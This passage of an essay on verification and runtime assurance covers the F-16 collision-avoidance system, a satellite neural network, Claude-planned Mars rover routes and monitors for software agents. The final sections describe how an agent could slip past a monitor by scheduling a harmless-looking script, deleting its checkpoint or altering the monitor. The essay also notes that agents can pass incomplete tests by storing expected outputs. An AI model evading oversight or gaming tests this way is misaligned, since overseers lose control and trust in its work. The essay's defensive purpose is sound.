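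Misreading is less likely in mathematics than in office work, because many specialists know what a famous conjecture means and can check the formal version against that meaning. The manager's request has only one author, who may not have decided what it means.

### Where software tests fall

A program that sorts a list has a short, complete requirement: its output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. The second condition is needed because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the first. With both conditions, a theorem prover can establish that a sorting program is correct for every possible input.

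Most programs have no short, complete description, so programmers write tests. A test result is as definite as a proof check in Lean, but it covers only the inputs someone chose, so a program that stored the expected outputs for those inputs would pass every test.

Repeated attempts make this weakness worse. Suppose an agent never finds a correct program, and each wrong one has a 2% chance of passing the tests. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 50 wrong programs passes is

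1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

If the kernel and the formal statement are sound, Lean will not accept an incorrect proof, however many times the agent tries. An agent's persistence is therefore an advantage unless the requirement is incomplete, in which case it is a risk.

Tests also tend to check a program's output but not its other effects. Every automated test might pass after the database clean-up even though the colleague's data was gone.

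### Which tasks qualify

| Agent's task | What a program can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem | Every step of the proof | Whether the formal statement says what they meant |
| Schedule deliveries under written constraints | Whether the schedule meets every constraint | Whether the constraints match the roads and drivers |
| Repair a fault in a program | Behaviour on the tested inputs | Behaviour on all other inputs, and side effects |
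| Issue refunds under a company policy | Whether each action follows the rules | Whether the customer is telling the truth |
| Clean up a database or negotiate with a supplier | Limits on what the agent may touch or spend | What a good result would be |

The last two rows include much of the work that people want to delegate. Rules can prevent particular kinds of harm in this work without defining success. They can also prevent some tasks from being finished, as happened in the trials of Soteria.

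Companies can add checkable requirements most easily for work that repeats. Flight engineers could justify spending weeks on a rule because every later plan had to obey it. A business that processes thousands of refunds can justify the same effort, but it would not be worthwhile for a one-off clean-up that takes an afternoon.

For a one-off task, an agent can ask the manager what a request means. If the request has two plausible readings, a planner can look for an action that one permits and the other forbids, such as deleting the fake accounts that the automated tests use. The agent can then ask whether that action is allowed, which the manager may find easier to answer than a request for a complete specification.

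Developers can also replace a condition that nobody can define with one that a program can evaluate. Instead of requiring that nobody needs a deleted row, the rule could require the agent to keep a copy:

AG (delete(r) → copy_kept(r, 30 days))

A checker can enforce this without knowing anyone's plans, and a colleague who finds a row missing has a month to restore it. The same substitution doesn't work for an email or a payment to a stranger, which the agent may be unable to take back. For those, someone has to decide in advance what the agent may send and to whom.

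## Whether a verified system can contain an unverified component

Keeping a copy of every deleted row for 30 days gives people time to reverse an agent's mistakes, though it doesn't prevent them. Aerospace engineers use a similar idea, called *runtime assurance*, when they cannot verify a controller. They let it act only while a trusted program could still bring the craft to safety. If this works for language-model agents, developers would have to verify only the parts around the model, which would greatly weaken the case against assurance before deployment.

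*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller was a person, but the same method can protect a craft from an unverified autopilot or neural network.

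### The monitor and the backup

Engineers divide the control system into a primary controller, a monitor and a backup controller. At every step:

1. The primary controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state the craft would reach if it took that action.
3. Starting from the predicted state, the monitor simulates the backup controller. It checks that the backup would bring the craft to a state where it can remain safely, without breaking a limit on the way.
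4. If the check succeeds, the craft takes the proposed action. If not, the backup takes over.

Let *x* be the current state and *u* the proposed action, and let *y* = F(x, u) be the predicted next state. Let bᵢ(y) be the state after the backup has run for *i* steps from *y*. *A* is the set of allowed states, and *S* is the part of *A* in which the backup can keep the craft indefinitely. The monitor accepts *u* if

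bᵢ(y) ∈ A for i = 0, 1, …, N − 1, and b_N(y) ∈ S

where "∈" means "is in". For a car, *S* contains the states in which it is standing still somewhere safe. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its engineers use a circle it can keep flying. A spacecraft can use an orbit that stays clear of its neighbours without engine power.

The guarantee follows by induction, like the proof about the heated box. Suppose the craft has a safe way out now. If the monitor accepts an action, the craft will still have a safe way out afterwards, because the monitor has checked for one. If the monitor rejects the action, the craft follows the way out it already had. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller chooses its actions, so engineers can replace or retrain the controller without repeating the proof.

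The backup can also be an unverified program, as long as the monitor confirms each escape path before the craft relies on it. If the backup later fails to find a new path, the craft follows the last confirmed one.

### Stopping before a wall

Suppose a learned driver steers a car towards a wall at 20 metres per second and keeps proposing to hold that speed. The brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

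v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

and the monitor checks once a second.

| Distance to the wall | Distance after one more second at this speed | Could the car still stop? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 70 m | yes | hold speed |
| 70 m | 50 m | yes | hold speed |
| 50 m | 30 m | no | brake now |

The car stops 10 metres from the wall. A monitor that only blocked collisions would have let the car keep driving until it was 10 metres away, because until then no proposed action would have caused a collision. By then, braking could not have prevented the crash. Most rule enforcement for software agents works like this simpler monitor. It blocks an action that breaks a rule but does not check that a safe way out remains.

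The calculation depends on how quickly the car can slow down. On a wet road the brakes might slow it by only 3 metres per second every second, so it would need about 67 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumed dry-road braking would start braking 50 metres from the wall, and the car would hit it at 10 metres per second. Engineers can avoid this by always assuming wet-road braking. The car then brakes at 70 metres and stops in time on either surface, but on a dry road it stops 30 metres short of the wall.

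For more complicated machines, engineers often cannot find a formula like the one for stopping distance, so the monitor has to simulate the escape while the craft is moving. Small errors in the measurements or the model affect the result more the further ahead it simulates. A simulation that calculates the craft's position only at certain moments could also miss a collision that happens between those moments.

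The F-16 system's designers ranked their requirements as do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions, in that order. The system must not pull up while the jet is landing or refuelling in the air, for example, so it needs information about what the pilot is doing as well as where the aircraft is heading. It also had to avoid unnecessary interventions. One pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would lead pilots to switch it off. To find out what pilots would accept, researchers had them fly towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable. The designers then set the system to act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

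Hobbs and her co-authors say that runtime assurance is meant to supplement engineers' confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. If the monitor constantly has to override the controller, the system will get little done, and each override depends on the monitor's model being right.

### A neural network that pointed a satellite

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) describe taking a neural network from simulation to orbit. The network helped control a 6U CubeSat, which is about the size of a large shoebox. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of an assigned direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. It chose a series of orientations, and conventional software turned the satellite to each one. The University of Würzburg had already flown a network that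 directly commanded a satellite's reaction wheels and magnetic coils.

The researchers trained the network by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a score. They then tested it in increasingly realistic conditions.

| Stage | Real equipment | Tests before flight |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | None; textbook equations of motion | Thousands |
| More detailed simulation | None; a model of the actual satellite | Number not reported |
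| Processor in the loop | The spacecraft's type of processor | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | The processor and a twin of the satellite's attitude control board | 8 |

At every stage, the network's decisions changed the simulated satellite's motion, which changed the network's next input. Conventional tests often use recorded data, so they cannot show how one decision affects the next.

The processor tests showed that the network was sending new orientations too often for the satellite to settle between turns, and that the software had an error in how it calculated the orientations. The researchers corrected both problems before the flight.

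In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor pointed far enough from the Sun. As the Sun approached the assigned direction, the network turned the sensor away, and after about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30 degrees off target. The designers wanted this behavior because they considered avoiding the Sun more important than pointing at the target.

Afterwards, the researchers reran the ground tests from the satellite's actual starting position. The simulated and real orientations differed by less than 5 degrees most of the time, with the largest differences just after big turns. This agreement is important because most of the evidence has to come from the thousands of simulations, which are useful only if the simulated satellite behaves like the real one. Even if all eight hardware tests had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 31%, at 95% confidence.

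The researchers also built BetterNet, a statistical monitor that reads the network's internal activity and estimates how likely the network is to meet its requirements. On the flight data, this estimate began to fall at about 900 seconds, about 350 seconds before the sensor went off target. BetterNet also indicated that the situation resembled the simulations used to build it. Such an early warning could give a backup time to take over, but BetterNet itself cannot intervene.

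Runtime assurance is the part of the framework that can intervene, and Hobbs and colleagues leave its performance to a later paper. They also note that a safeguard that monitors only the chosen orientations has limited power over turning speed and torque, because other software determines those. The flight is therefore good evidence for staged testing but much weaker evidence for containment, since the network avoided the Sun without needing intervention.

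### Two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that engineers at JPL had planned using Anthropic's language model, Claude. Neither organisation names the version. Claude chose the waypoints from Earth and was not part of the rover's onboard planner.

According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers gave the model data and advice from years of driving rovers, and it worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and joined ten-metre segments into a route. After reviewing and revising its draft, it wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which JPL's drivers also use.

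The engineers ran the commands through a simulation of the rover that tracked more than 500,000 variables. The simulation checked that the commands would work with the flight software, and predicted the rover's position and any hazards along the way. The rover's drivers then reviewed the route and made minor changes. They had a clearer view, from ground-level pictures, of the sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and divided the route more finely there.

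Anthropic says Claude had not seen those pictures, but JPL says the AI used the same images and data as human planners. If Anthropic's account is right, the review was valuable partly because the drivers had information the model lacked. A reviewer who saw only the model's inputs might have missed the problem.

Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second. Its own navigation system steers around obstacles between waypoints. The engineers estimate that using Claude this way could halve the time it takes to plan a route.

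A language model could fill this role because a list of waypoints is a small, closed set of instructions, JPL already had a simulator for it, and the rover could safely stay parked while people studied the route. Neither account reports whether the simulation rejected any of Claude's drafts, so each check's contribution is unclear. Two successful drives are also too few to estimate the failure rate with any precision. They do show that a mission can use an unverifiable component when trusted programs and people examine everything it produces.

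### Agents that schedule satellites

A checker can reject a bad plan, but it cannot ensure that the planner produces a good one. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on five kinds of space scheduling. A physics program tracked each satellite's orbit, battery, data storage and turning time. The agents could consult this program, propose actions and read explanations of any constraint they had broken. The program also validated their final plans. Six models each attempted five cases of every task, with up to two hours per case.

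| Task | Measure | Best conventional method | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share antennas among deep-space missions | Unmet requests, on a scale from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Observe the same places repeatedly | Average gap between observations (lower is better) | 13.65 hours | 18.83 hours |
| Photograph whole regions | Area covered | 3% | 11% |
| Take pairs of pictures for 3D maps | Targets covered | 0% | 18% |
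| Link distant ground stations | Time with a working connection | 0% | 7% |

Wang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that agents "substantially underperform specialized solvers", but their results support this only for the first two of the five tasks. Agents did better on the other three, though there they competed against simple programs that the researchers had not tuned and had stopped after about 20 minutes. In earlier work, the best solver for the antenna task took about 20 hours. The researchers mostly tested small, fast models from 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger.

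The agents' failures had more to do with strategy than with safety. To link two distant ground stations, most looked for a single satellite visible from both, which the curve of the Earth usually makes impossible. One agent found no such satellite and concluded that the task was impossible. Only Kat Coder Pro relayed the signal through a chain of satellites, and it succeeded in two of five cases. When photographing regions, agents often laid out strips without checking which direction the satellites would travel. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5's coverage rose from 0% to 8% after the researchers told it to work out a strategy first.

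Containing an unverified agent with a validator is enough only where doing nothing is an acceptable result. The validator can prevent the agent from ordering a turn that a satellite cannot complete, but a valid plan may still photograph nothing. A commercial imaging satellite would then waste a day. If the plan was instead supposed to provide the radio link for a landing and failed to, the lander could be lost.

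Engineers also plan to run language models on the Moon. ServeTheHome's *This is the Storage of Spaceborne Computer 4* reports that a new HPE computer will run them on a lunar lander. Another such test is planned for FLIP, a rover built by Astrolab. In May, Astrolab (2026) expected FLIP to launch late in the year on the Griffin-1 lander, and NASA's *Astrobotic’s Griffin-1 Lunar Lander* gives the lander's destination as Mons Mouton, near the south pole. The FLIP test will provide evidence about containment only if a model's output can affect the rover or its instruments. Otherwise, it will mainly test the computer.

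### Safe states on an ordinary computer

Runtime assurance can contain even a hostile controller if the system can always reach a safe state, the monitor can predict the effects of each action, and every action passes through the monitor. Each condition is harder to meet for an agent with a command line and an email account than for a car or a satellite.

A car that has stopped is usually safe, but an agent that stops halfway through reorganising a database may leave it unusable. Developers can create a safe state by saving a checkpoint, a complete copy to which they can return. Suppose a company can restore 2 gigabytes a minute and can tolerate an outage of 10 minutes. The monitor then accepts a change only if

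data changed since the checkpoint ≤ 2 × 10 = 20 gigabytes

When the agent has changed 18 gigabytes, the monitor will allow it to change 1 more gigabyte but not 5 more. The agent must then wait until someone has checked its work and saved a new checkpoint, because a checkpoint that contains the agent's mistakes is not a safe state. Like the rule for the car, this one depends on how well the backup works. If the company can restore only 1 gigabyte a minute, the outage could last 20 minutes.

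Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo a sent email, a payment, or what a customer has already done because of a wrong price. Developers can sometimes delay the effect so that someone can stop it. If the system holds outgoing emails for an hour, a person can cancel them, provided that someone reads them in that time. Where no delay is possible, the monitor has to reject the action unless someone has approved it in advance.

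Prediction is easier in some ways for software than for aircraft. Developers can test a proposed change on a copy of the database, which runs the same software as the original and so may be more accurate than any flight simulation. There is also more time to check, since a database change can often wait an hour, while an F-16 keeps falling as its monitor calculates. But other people may change the data during that hour, so the monitor has to check again just before the change takes effect.

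There is no such copy of a supplier, a customer or the public web. The monitor also needs a definition of the allowed states, so defining "needed" is still difficult.

On a spacecraft, the last condition depends mostly on how the components are connected. The satellite's network could only send orientations to the control software. An agent with a command line can save a script that runs the next day, and the monitor may approve this step because saving a file looks harmless. If the agent's account has enough permissions, it can also delete the checkpoint or change the monitor. Developers therefore have to run the monitor and the restore program under accounts that the agent cannot access, and apply the same checks to any program the agent creates. The cybersecurity tests showed that stating a boundary in writing is not enough.

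### Testing with the worst controller available

Runtime assurance is supposed to work with any primary controller, so testing it with one that already acts safely reveals little. A stronger test would use a controller designed to issue unsafe commands. For example, the satellite experiment could fly a network built to steer the sensor towards the Sun, to see whether the monitor and backup turn it away in time.

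Such tests are difficult for space systems. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues explain in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) that no facility on Earth can fully reproduce the conditions of space. A mistake in orbit could also lead to a collision and create debris that causes more collisions, which discourages engineers from launching a prototype just to test it.

Developers can make as many copies of a computer system as they can afford. For a job such as database maintenance, they could replace the agent with a model instructed to do damage, and give human attackers the same access. They could also interrupt ordinary runs at random moments, trigger the backup, and check that the system returns to its checkpoint within the promised time. By the 3/p rule, 3,000 successful recoveries in a row would rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 for random interruptions. This bound would not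 apply to the attackers' attempts, which are not random.

The developers would also have to count how many tasks an honest agent completes under the same monitor, since a monitor that blocks everything would pass every other test. If the agent stayed useful and attackers could not cause lasting damage, the monitor would have contained an unverified component, at least for that job. If attackers kept succeeding through emails, payments or leaked data, the developers would know which actions still need a person's approval.
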